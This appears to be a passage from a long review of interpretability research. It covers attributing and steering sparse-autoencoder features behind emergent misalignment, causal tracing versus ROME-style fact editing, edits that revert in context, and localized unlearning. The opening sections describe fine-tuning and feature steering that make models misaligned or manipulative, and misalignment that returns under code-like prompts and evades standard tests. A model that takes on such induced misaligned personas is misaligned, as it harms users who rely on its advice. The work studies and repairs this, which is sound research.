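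Steering was a separate check on the attributions because it measured newly generated answers instead of relying on the gradient. Many, but not all, of the top features passed, so a high attribution difference was a good reason to test a feature, but the test was still necessary. The attribution ranking used gradients and compared good and bad answers from one model, while the activity ranking compared two models, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the gradients from that of the paired answers.

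### The "provocative" feature

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both cases. It was also the strongest of the tested features for steering a well-behaved model toward either behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing report a 53% increase in misalignment and a 40% increase in undesirable validation.

The 53% must be in percentage points, because the model had no misaligned behaviour before steering and a relative increase from zero is undefined. OpenAI also defines its misalignment score as the percentage of answers that a second model classifies as misaligned, and Wang and colleagues describe their steering results as absolute changes. Steering with this one feature therefore made about half of the answers misaligned. The 40% is probably in percentage points too, although Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't give the starting rate for validation.

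They call it the "provocative" feature. The words its direction promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "revolt". GPT-5 described the texts that most activate the feature as long political arguments, and the answers produced by steering with it as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. A label based only on the activating texts might have been "political commentary", which would have been little help in predicting the effects of steering, as with the features that Arad and colleagues tested. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a similar mismatch in two smaller models. Steering with features that were most active on an AI's disclaimers about itself produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in the other.

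Dupre la Tour and Mossing head their result "A 'provocative' feature causes both phenomena". Their steering experiment shows that the feature can produce both behaviours in a model that didn't have them. The attributions suggest that it also contributed to the misaligned models' bad answers, but attributions are estimates. The figures of 53 and 40 points measure how much worse the feature can make a good model, so they don't show how much a repair would improve a misaligned one.

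### Features that did cause an answer and features that could

The gradient alone identifies features that could cause an answer if they were more active. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the feature's activity, which favours features that were active on the prompt and so may have caused the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore consider the gradient better for finding features that can steer the model toward a given answer, and attribution better for explaining why the model gave an answer. When the aim is to explain an answer, they recommend using answers the model itself generated, as they did.

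Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) later compared the two for steering in an experiment on images, *From Activation to Intervention*. They used one SAE for small patches of an image and another for a vision model's summary of the whole image. To strengthen or weaken a summary feature, they chose a set of patch features, combined their directions and added the result to the patches' activations. They then converted the altered activations back into an image and ran the vision model on it to see what had changed.

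Choosing patch features by the gradient alone gave a larger response at small steering strengths than choosing by gradient and activity together, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing would expect. But the response levelled off sooner as the strength increased. Using both was also more selective, meaning that the intended summary feature changed more relative to the others. This advantage grew with set size, although the gradient alone was slightly more selective for very small sets.

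The likely reason is that selecting by gradient picked features that had nothing to do with the image. In sets of 128, 96.0% of the selected features were inactive in every patch that Gu and colleagues edited. One patch feature with strong average activity ranked second when they took activity into account, but only 146th by gradient alone. For large edits, features that did contribute can therefore be better targets than features that only could have contributed. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because some of the failures occurred when large edits damaged the reconstructed image.

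### Inducing misalignment and repairing it

A feature that can induce a behaviour is not necessarily its usual cause. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each feature's activity after fine-tuning on bad advice with its activity after fine-tuning on good advice. From the features whose activity had increased or decreased most, they selected 126 whose descriptions suggested a connection with misalignment, such as manipulation, sarcasm or refusing harmful requests.

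Only 25 of the 126 features caused misalignment when Vetter and colleagues added them to well-behaved models, and a feature's rank by change in activity did not predict its effect. The descriptions were more useful than this ranking. In three of the models, the selected features produced misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for random features from the same shortlists.

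The most powerful feature is in Gemma 3 27B and is active on attempts to turn the assistant "evil". Steering with it made 62% of the answers misaligned, while fine-tuning the same model on bad advice made at most 35% misaligned. Steering can push this feature hard enough to produce more misaligned answers than the training did, but this doesn't show how much of the training's effect comes from the feature.

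Vetter and colleagues then tried subtracting the harmful features from the misaligned models. Subtracting a Gemma 2 feature associated with megalomaniacal declarations reduced misalignment to about 1%. But subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it across models trained on bad medical, legal and security advice. Anyone who chose which feature to subtract based on how strongly it induced misalignment could therefore have chosen the wrong one.

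Other features are good for repairing misaligned models but poor at inducing misalignment. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour examined the features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Activity fell most in an "assistant persona" feature, normally most active where the assistant's reply begins. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But subtracting the features that worked best for repair from the original model often did little to make it misaligned, so they seem to protect against misalignment without causing it.

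The attribution formula can give a protective feature a high score for a bad answer. If the feature is less active than usual, and more activity would make the bad answer less likely, both factors in the formula are negative, so their product is positive. The score is reasonable, since the feature's low activity contributed to the answer. But a researcher who responded by subtracting the feature would push the model further toward the bad answer. To decide whether to add or subtract the feature, they also need to check the sign of the gradient.

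A feature that reduces misalignment may also damage the model's other abilities, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing reported no test for this in their attribution study. In the companion study, all the repair features except the assistant persona made the model less coherent. Wang and colleagues increased the steering strength until up to 10% of answers were incoherent, which is useful for finding causes but would be unacceptable in most products.

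### Blocking the features during training

A stronger test of whether misalignment normally depends on certain features is to hold them down during the training that produces it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 20 features that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. While fine-tuning on bad financial advice, they compared the features' activity with that in a frozen copy of the original model and penalized changes in the harmful direction:

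total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × squared harmful changes in the 20 features.

The researchers used a penalty to try to train the model to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious elsewhere. Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with little loss of coherence. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

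The 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. A penalty between these two strengths reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.1% in relative terms. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized random features, or features chosen only by their change in activity, misalignment fell less or not at all. This is good evidence that fine-tuning normally produces misalignment through the features they had tested by steering.

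When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty on these features. A new search found other features in the same layer that could also steer the model toward misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower. As with the backup attention heads in GPT-2, suppressing the usual cause can leave substitutes available.

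### Repair without attribution

Wang and colleagues also found a simple repair that required no search for features. They further fine-tuned a GPT-4o model on secure code after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a figure that came from a single ambiguous case. The same amount of training on correct health advice left 0.5% misaligned, even though the original problem had come from code.

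Retraining on secure code appeared to undo more of the original training than retraining on health advice did. The model retrained on health advice was the more likely of the two to write insecure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level of activity. Both models improved on a wider range of bad behaviours, but some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

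Wang and colleagues tested this repair on the insecure-code model, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered a model trained on bad health information, so the results don't establish which method works better. But for someone who has a few hundred good examples and can fine-tune the model, retraining is the obvious first thing to try. It also provides a baseline for judging a repair based on attribution, which should either work better or have fewer side effects.

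The retrained model may still be misaligned in situations that resemble the original training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a system prompt instructing it to format its answers as Python strings, as though it were writing code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The remaining risk was small, but the standard test would have missed most of it. Steering could also leave misalignment that researchers would miss if they tested the model only on ordinary questions.

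Developers may be able to avoid the problem by stopping the original fine-tuning earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the models learned the intended task before they became misaligned.

SAE features can still help developers notice a problem that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. When 5% of the data was bad, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Monitoring the feature only requires measuring its activity, but the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already tested it by steering.

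## Editing facts in the layers that causal tracing points to

Developers sometimes want to correct a single fact that a language model has wrong without retraining the model. A common approach since 2022 has been to find the layer that seems to hold the fact and change its weights. Researchers find the layer through causal tracing, in which they intervene on the model and measure the result. Although this should make the attribution more trustworthy than the observational scores that mislead people choosing SAE features, an accurate trace can still be a poor guide to editing, because the edit is a different intervention from the one the trace measured.

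### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing for facts along with an editing method based on it. One of their examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". A trace has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record all its activations.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer, and run the model again. It can no longer tell what the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give a similar example in which the probability fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
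3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one word position in one layer, put back the activation recorded in step 1. Then let the rest of the computation continue.

The result for that position and layer is

tracing effect = P("Seattle" with noise and one activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

Repeating step 3 for each activation gives a map of effects. A large effect means the restored activation carried enough information to bring the answer back.

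Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Every layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward module (also called an MLP), which processes each word position separately. At the last token of the name, restoring the output of feed-forward modules recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

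### Writing a new fact into a layer

Their editing method is called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward module as a memory. The matrix receives a list of numbers that identifies the subject, called a key, and turns it into another list, called a value, that represents what the model recalls. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. Find the key k\*. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and average the numbers that reach W at the end of the name.
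2. Find a new value v\*. Search for an output of the module that would make the model complete the prompt with "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. Change the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

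fraction = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose C has no effect and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) gets none of the change, while a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of it. The edit stays specific only if other subjects' keys are different enough from k\*.

This calculation doesn't require the old fact to have come from the edited layer. The term Wk\* is the layer's output for the Space Needle before the edit, even if that output had nothing to do with Seattle. If some value v\* at that layer would lead to "Paris", ROME can insert it.

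Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability. After 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on nearly all edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

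Meng and colleagues also tried editing at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name and generalized best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where the average tracing effect was highest. The researchers took this as confirmation that the modules they had traced store the facts. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, then used average tracing results to choose where to edit. It is natural to infer that a fact should be changed where it is stored.

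However, Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, the causal trace of a particular fact might not matter much for editing it.

### Testing the inference fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a layer works better for facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer. They used GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

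The researchers edited each fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. If p is the probability of the new answer, they measured success as

rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before),

which is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain. They traced five adjacent layers at a time and expressed the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovered.

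At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing suggested that the layer held the fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

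Much of the 94.7% of variation explained probably comes from the poor results at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on paraphrases and on similar subjects. It also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a version of the attribution that set activations to zero instead of restoring them.

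### When tracing did relate to success

Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. GPT-J correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain, and the usual task is to make it answer "Sweden". One variant erased the fact by making "Spain" less likely, and another strengthened it by making "Spain" more likely. A third changed the answer to whatever the model had produced when noise was added to the subject. In the last, called Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to answer "Spain" anyway.

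Hase and colleagues ran all five tasks with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results explained at most 1.5 percentage points more, except for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where they added up to 3.2 points and the relationship was statistically significant. Strengthening a fact in a normal prompt had no such relationship with tracing, so the researchers attribute the difference to the noisy input.

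Tracing became somewhat informative about which layer to edit when the edit had to restore the same answer on the same damaged prompt as the trace. But nobody needs to edit models for damaged prompts, and even in this case always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing identifies which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, but someone planning an edit needs to know which weights to change to get a different answer. The researchers still see value in tracing because it helped reveal the importance of feed-forward modules at the end of the subject's name, and ROME works better there than at other word positions.

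Part of the confusion comes from saying that a layer "stores" a fact. This could mean that a researcher can read the fact from the layer's activations, that restoring or disrupting those activations changes the model's answer, or that editing the layer's weights can change the fact. Each claim needs its own evidence. Causal tracing supports the claim about restoring activations, while ROME relies on the claim about editing weights.

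### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Each layer of a language model adds to a running total that later layers read. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can therefore override information from other layers. Suppose three layers each add one unit of support for "Seattle". Editing a fourth layer to add five units for "Paris" would change the answer to "Paris", even though that layer had no part in the original answer. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They offer this as a hypothesis and note that it would be surprising in one respect, because later layers depend on correct information from earlier ones.

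Later experiments suggest there is little to gain from finding the right layer for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used an improved version of ROME to edit facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. On CounterFact, choosing the best layer for each fact gave perfect rewrite accuracy in all three models, while using one fixed layer for every fact gave 98.7%, 99.95% and 100%. Even a perfect method for locating individual facts could therefore have added at most 1.3 percentage points. The potential gain was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of longer biographical texts, at 6.4 points for GPT-2 XL and 7.6 for Gemma.

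The best fixed layer depended on the model much more than on the dataset. Datta and colleagues found good layers by trying edits on a tenth of the data, and those layers also worked well on the rest. They then looked for a way to find them without making any edits, and settled on a score based on gradients:

score of layer L = sum over facts of [ gradient for the old answer · gradient for the new answer ].

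The score is high when the same changes to the layer's weights would move the model's loss on both answers in the same direction. Across four datasets and three editing methods on GPT-2 XL, edits to layers chosen this way scored better overall than edits to layers chosen by tracing in eleven of the twelve combinations. The average advantage was only about 2%, but rewrite accuracy on WikiBio improved by up to 19% for Gemma. The gradient method was also at least 30 times faster than trying every layer.

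This attribution covers the weights that the edit will change and, unlike a trace of the old answer, takes the new answer into account. The result fits the pattern seen in SAE features, where gradients predicted the effects of interventions better than observational scores did. Layers chosen by tracing were still better than randomly chosen ones. That is compatible with Hase and colleagues' results, because traces averaged over many facts can identify a useful region of a model even if the trace of one fact does not help with editing that fact.

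Even on average, how well tracing effects match edit success depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing and editing in models that fill in hidden words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, average tracing effects and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked in later layers where tracing effects had declined.

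Tracing the same fact can also point to different layers depending on how the prompt is worded. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), an interactive tool for tracing and editing, three prompts about the location of the Eiffel Tower pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20, and two prompts about the Space Needle pointed to layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but someone who wanted to edit the fact itself would have no obvious reason to prefer one wording's layer over another's.

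### Successful edits in random places

Researchers have also used the inference in reverse. If they edit the part of a model they think is responsible for a behaviour and the behaviour changes as expected, they count this as evidence that they found the right part. Wang and Veitch (2025) show how weak that evidence can be in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They studied truthfulness instead of individual facts, and edited the outputs of attention heads instead of feed-forward weights.

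They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered each head along the difference between its average activations on true and false answers. The score was the product of how truthful and how informative the new answers were.

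To check whether these heads were special, Wang and Veitch ran a matched random control: they did the same with 16 random heads and repeated this 16 times. The selected heads did significantly better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect.

But the simple steering method might have favoured the selected heads. The selection and the steering directions came from the same activations, so heads with inaccurate probes may also have had noisy directions. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. The training rewarded the model for preferring true answers to false ones and changed only the heads in that set.

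With these optimized edits, the 16 selected heads performed about as well as fine-tuning across all heads, but the same random heads often did just as well when edited the same way. Without that comparison, the first result would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

The result held even for single heads. Wang and Veitch optimized edits for 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time, and the edits to 5 of them matched the full fine-tuning. None of those 5 heads had a particularly accurate probe. If several unrelated places each give complete control over a behaviour, a successful edit at one of them doesn't show that the behaviour is located there.

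The selected heads still had a small advantage at assigning higher probabilities to true answers in multiple-choice questions. They may be involved in what the model represents as true without being the only places where an intervention can control what it writes. They are still the better choice for someone who can only use the simple steering method. The experiment undermines the claim about location, and shows that a random control can mislead if the intervention suits the selected targets better than the random ones.

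### Edits that pass the test but leave the old answer recoverable

Even an edit in the best layer may not replace the old fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but returns to the old one in certain contexts. In their example, ROME changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new name. But if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt, the model answers "Joe Biden" again.

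Xie and colleagues used three kinds of context: a short Wikipedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one above. The table shows results, in percentages, for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact. An edit passes the standard test if the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt.

| Editing method | Passes the standard test | Old answer returns after a summary | After repetition | After a question |
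|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 73 | 68 | 35 |
| PMET | 95–99.5 | 70 | 67 | 39 |
| MEND | 98–100 | 35 | 34 | 34 |

AlphaEdit and PMET are later methods that also edit selected layers. MEND uses a separate network, trained in advance, to calculate the weight changes. Its edits reverted too, so the problem is not confined to methods that rely on tracing.

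Xie and colleagues built the test set only from cases in which an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so these percentages do not estimate how often edits revert in general. All three contexts mention the old answer, and language models tend to repeat names from their prompts, so the model may sometimes be copying the name instead of recalling the fact.

Xie and colleagues traced the reversions to certain attention heads in later layers, which add support for the old answer at the end of the prompt. After ROME edits, ablating these heads lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36% and raised that of the new one from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore contribute to the reversion, but even without them the old answer remained more likely than the new one. The experiment can't separate recall from copying, since attention heads can do both. It does show that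 editing an early feed-forward module does not control everything that later layers add.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested edited models without putting the old answer in the prompt. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", for which "English" is now wrong. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the ordinary prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. The other eight editing methods they tested had similar results.

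They also made edits from negated statements, such as that her mother tongue is not English. After these edits with MEMIT, the models gave "English" or its equivalent as the answer to the ordinary prompt 81.5% of the time. The edits seem to have linked the subject to the answer, with the word "not" having little effect.

Negation is difficult for language models in general, so some of these errors may have little to do with editing. On WikiCounterfact, MEMIT's figure for negated prompts was only 6.2%, although it also succeeded on fewer ordinary prompts (77.5%). Still, an edited model can evidently write the new answer without treating it as true elsewhere. Another test avoids negation by asking whether the new statement is true or false. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer for 93.4% of MEMIT's CounterFact edits but judged the matching statement correctly for only 37.3%, which is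 worse than chance.

A superficial edit resembles a loan decision that changes although the applicant is no more likely to repay. In research on recourse, this is the difference between acceptance and improvement. In both cases, someone has optimized the result of a test without changing what the test was supposed to measure. ROME searches for a value that makes "Paris" likely after a particular prompt, and the standard test checks that prompt and some close paraphrases. The analogy is imperfect because a lender can eventually observe whether the applicant repays. A language model has no such separate outcome, so researchers can only judge an edit by the model's behaviour on a wider range of prompts. The same problem arises when the aim is to remove knowledge instead of replacing it.

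### Attribution after the edit

Some researchers now make the edit first and then use attribution to see what changed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) does this with attribution graphs, which map how a model's features influence each other and the model's answer. It compares the graphs from before and after a change to a fact and picks out the features that differ. In 24 edits, these features represented knowledge related to the answer as well as the answer's name. This method uses edits to find knowledge, so it is subject to Wang and Veitch's warning that a part of the model responding to an edit need not be where the model originally held the fact.

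In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) instead used attribution after an edit to design a better intervention. They divided the log-probability of an answer among the attention and feed-forward modules of each layer, then subtracted the unedited model's scores from the edited model's. They did this for successful edits by ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and a method that puts the new fact in the prompt.

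All four methods produced a similar pattern in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. Attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward modules both suppressed the old one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had changed only the feed-forward module at layer 17. The later attention probably scored highly because it carried the changed information to the end of the prompt, as Meng and colleagues had proposed.

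Cao and colleagues then built a steering method, MEGA, that acts on this later part of the computation without changing any weights. It learns to convert activations for the old fact into activations for the new one, and applies the conversion only when a detector classifies the prompt as being about the edited fact. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, for 120 edits from each dataset. The CounterFact average includes prompts that cast doubt on the new fact, and the average for the other dataset, Popular, includes questions that require reasoning from it.

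| Method | CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | CounterFact, LLaMA2-7B | Popular, GPT-2 XL | Popular, LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| MEMIT | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SAKE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| MEGA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

MEGA did much better than ROME on CounterFact, mainly because of the doubtful prompts. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's success rate was 100% on the edited prompts but 36% and 7% on the two kinds of doubtful prompts, while MEGA scored 100% on both kinds. These results are further evidence that the standard test overstates how firmly ROME establishes a fact.

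However, most of the improvement does not come from the attribution. SAKE, an earlier steering method with the same kind of detector, scored 0.93 and 0.91 by acting only on the last layer, without using attribution. MEGA's advantage of 0.03 to 0.04 over SAKE is a better estimate of what choosing layers by attribution might have added, though it also includes the effects of other differences between the two methods. On Popular, MEGA only matched SAKE in GPT-2 XL and did worse than ROME in LLaMA2-7B.

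Attribution after the edit suggested steering in the middle and later layers, but Cao and colleagues still had to compare results to choose the exact range. They report MEGA's best-performing range for each case, which for GPT-2 XL was layers 15 to 40 on CounterFact and 31 to 47 on Popular.

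## Unlearning restricted to the parameters blamed for a fact

Unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. A developer might want to remove private addresses, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge. Retraining without that data would do this exactly but costs too much for a large language model, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), a successful method should stop the model from giving the unwanted answers, even to reworded questions, preserve its other knowledge, and use less computation than retraining.

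Localized unlearning, as Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) define it, changes only a small, identified subset of the parameters. An attribution usually picks the subset. If M is 1 for each selected parameter and 0 for all others, one training step is

new weights = old weights − step size × M × update.

The update typically makes the answers in a "forget set" less likely while preserving those in a "retain set". Leaving most weights alone is meant to protect the rest of what the model knows.

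Two studies appear to disagree about whether the choice of parameters to update matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) found that it matters a great deal. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit even from updating exactly the parameters that held the knowledge.

### Storing a fact and passing it on

Guo and colleagues start from research that divides recall into two stages, as the account by Meng and colleagues does. Feed-forward modules in early layers look up an athlete's sport, then attention heads and feed-forward modules in later layers extract it and turn it into an answer.

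A toy calculation shows why an attribution might not tell these stages apart. Let s be the strength of the stored fact. Let a be the strength of the route that carries it to the answer when the model completes a sentence, and b the strength of the route it uses for multiple-choice questions:

completion = s × a

multiple choice = s × b

Suppose all three strengths are 1. Setting either s or a to 0 lowers the completion output from 1 to 0, so ablation scores them equally, as does the gradient. But setting a to 0 leaves the multiple-choice output at 1, and a little retraining could repair the route. Only setting s to 0 removes the fact from both outputs.

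In a real model, the scores may even be higher for the wrong stage. Guo and colleagues argue that the lookup is spread over several modules. They also argue that many facts share the same extraction parts, which have large and direct effects on the answer. They use "output tracing" for methods that score a part only by its effect on the final answer. The two they tested were causal tracing, which had already failed to predict where edits would succeed, and attribution patching, a faster approximation based on gradients.

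To find the lookup stage for sports facts, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they selected the feed-forward modules in those layers. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such a probe, so for those facts they first found the parts of the model that affect the answer directly, then the feed-forward modules that most affect it through those parts.

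### What happened to the athletes

The sports data covers 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In one task, Guo and colleagues trained a model to forget the sport of every basketball player while keeping the other facts and its general language ability. They then tested it with multiple-choice questions about athletes' sports, with golf as a fourth option, and measured its general knowledge with MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

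| Parameters updated | Forgotten facts | Retained facts | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward modules | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

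After unlearning restricted to the parameters identified by attribution patching, the model never completed the original sentence correctly but still chose the right sport from a list 76.7% of the time. The toy calculation predicts this result if training damages a route to the stored fact but leaves the fact in place. Updating the lookup modules lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 11.0% and left the model with slightly better general knowledge than updating the whole model did.

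However, a model that knew nothing about these athletes would be right about 25% of the time by guessing. A score of 11.0% suggests that the model had learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which it could do without getting any retained fact wrong because none had that answer. Updating all the feed-forward modules came closest to the guessing rate, at 27.9%. The random control is also weak, since it failed to unlearn even the original prompts. Guo and colleagues gave it the learning rate they had chosen for causal tracing, and a different rate might have worked better.

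In another task, the researchers changed the sport of 16 or 64 individual athletes to one of the other two, so the model could not succeed by avoiding a single word. Updating the lookup modules made the model choose the new sport in multiple-choice questions more often than any other selection did, by more than 40 percentage points. Updating these modules also worked best in multiple-choice questions on CounterFact, where the comparison included randomly chosen feed-forward modules. The CounterFact result is better evidence that the lookup stage itself matters, and not merely the decision to train feed-forward modules.

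Guo and colleagues also tried to bring the old facts back by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup modules. But models were also fairly resistant when the edits had updated the whole model, all the feed-forward modules or random parts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that output tracing was a poor guide than that targeting fact lookup has a special advantage. On CounterFact, at most 7% of the old answers returned after any method, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

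### Evidence that the fact remained

After the edits, Guo and colleagues trained new probes on athletes whose sports they had not changed, then applied the probes to the athletes whose sports they had changed. After edits to the components chosen by output tracing, the probes could still detect the old sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup modules, the probes detected the old sport least often and the new sport in the earliest layers.

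Part of this result was inevitable, because both output-tracing methods mostly selected later feed-forward modules in Gemma-7B, and changing a late layer cannot alter the activations in earlier ones. The probes confirm that the old information was still available to the layers above, but the evidence that the model would use it comes from the multiple-choice results.

For 16 CounterFact facts, the researchers also measured how much of each stage the methods selected. Attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction feed-forward modules but only 9% of those in the lookup modules. Causal tracing was more even, selecting 30% and 36%, respectively. When the researchers let each method switch off about six million weights, causal tracing removed 0.15% of the extraction modules and 0.13% of the lookup modules. The explanation therefore fits attribution patching well but is less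 convincing for causal tracing, which often selected weights in the lookup stage.

### Unlearning when the location is known

Lee and colleagues worked with a finer unit. A feed-forward module's output is a weighted sum,

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ,

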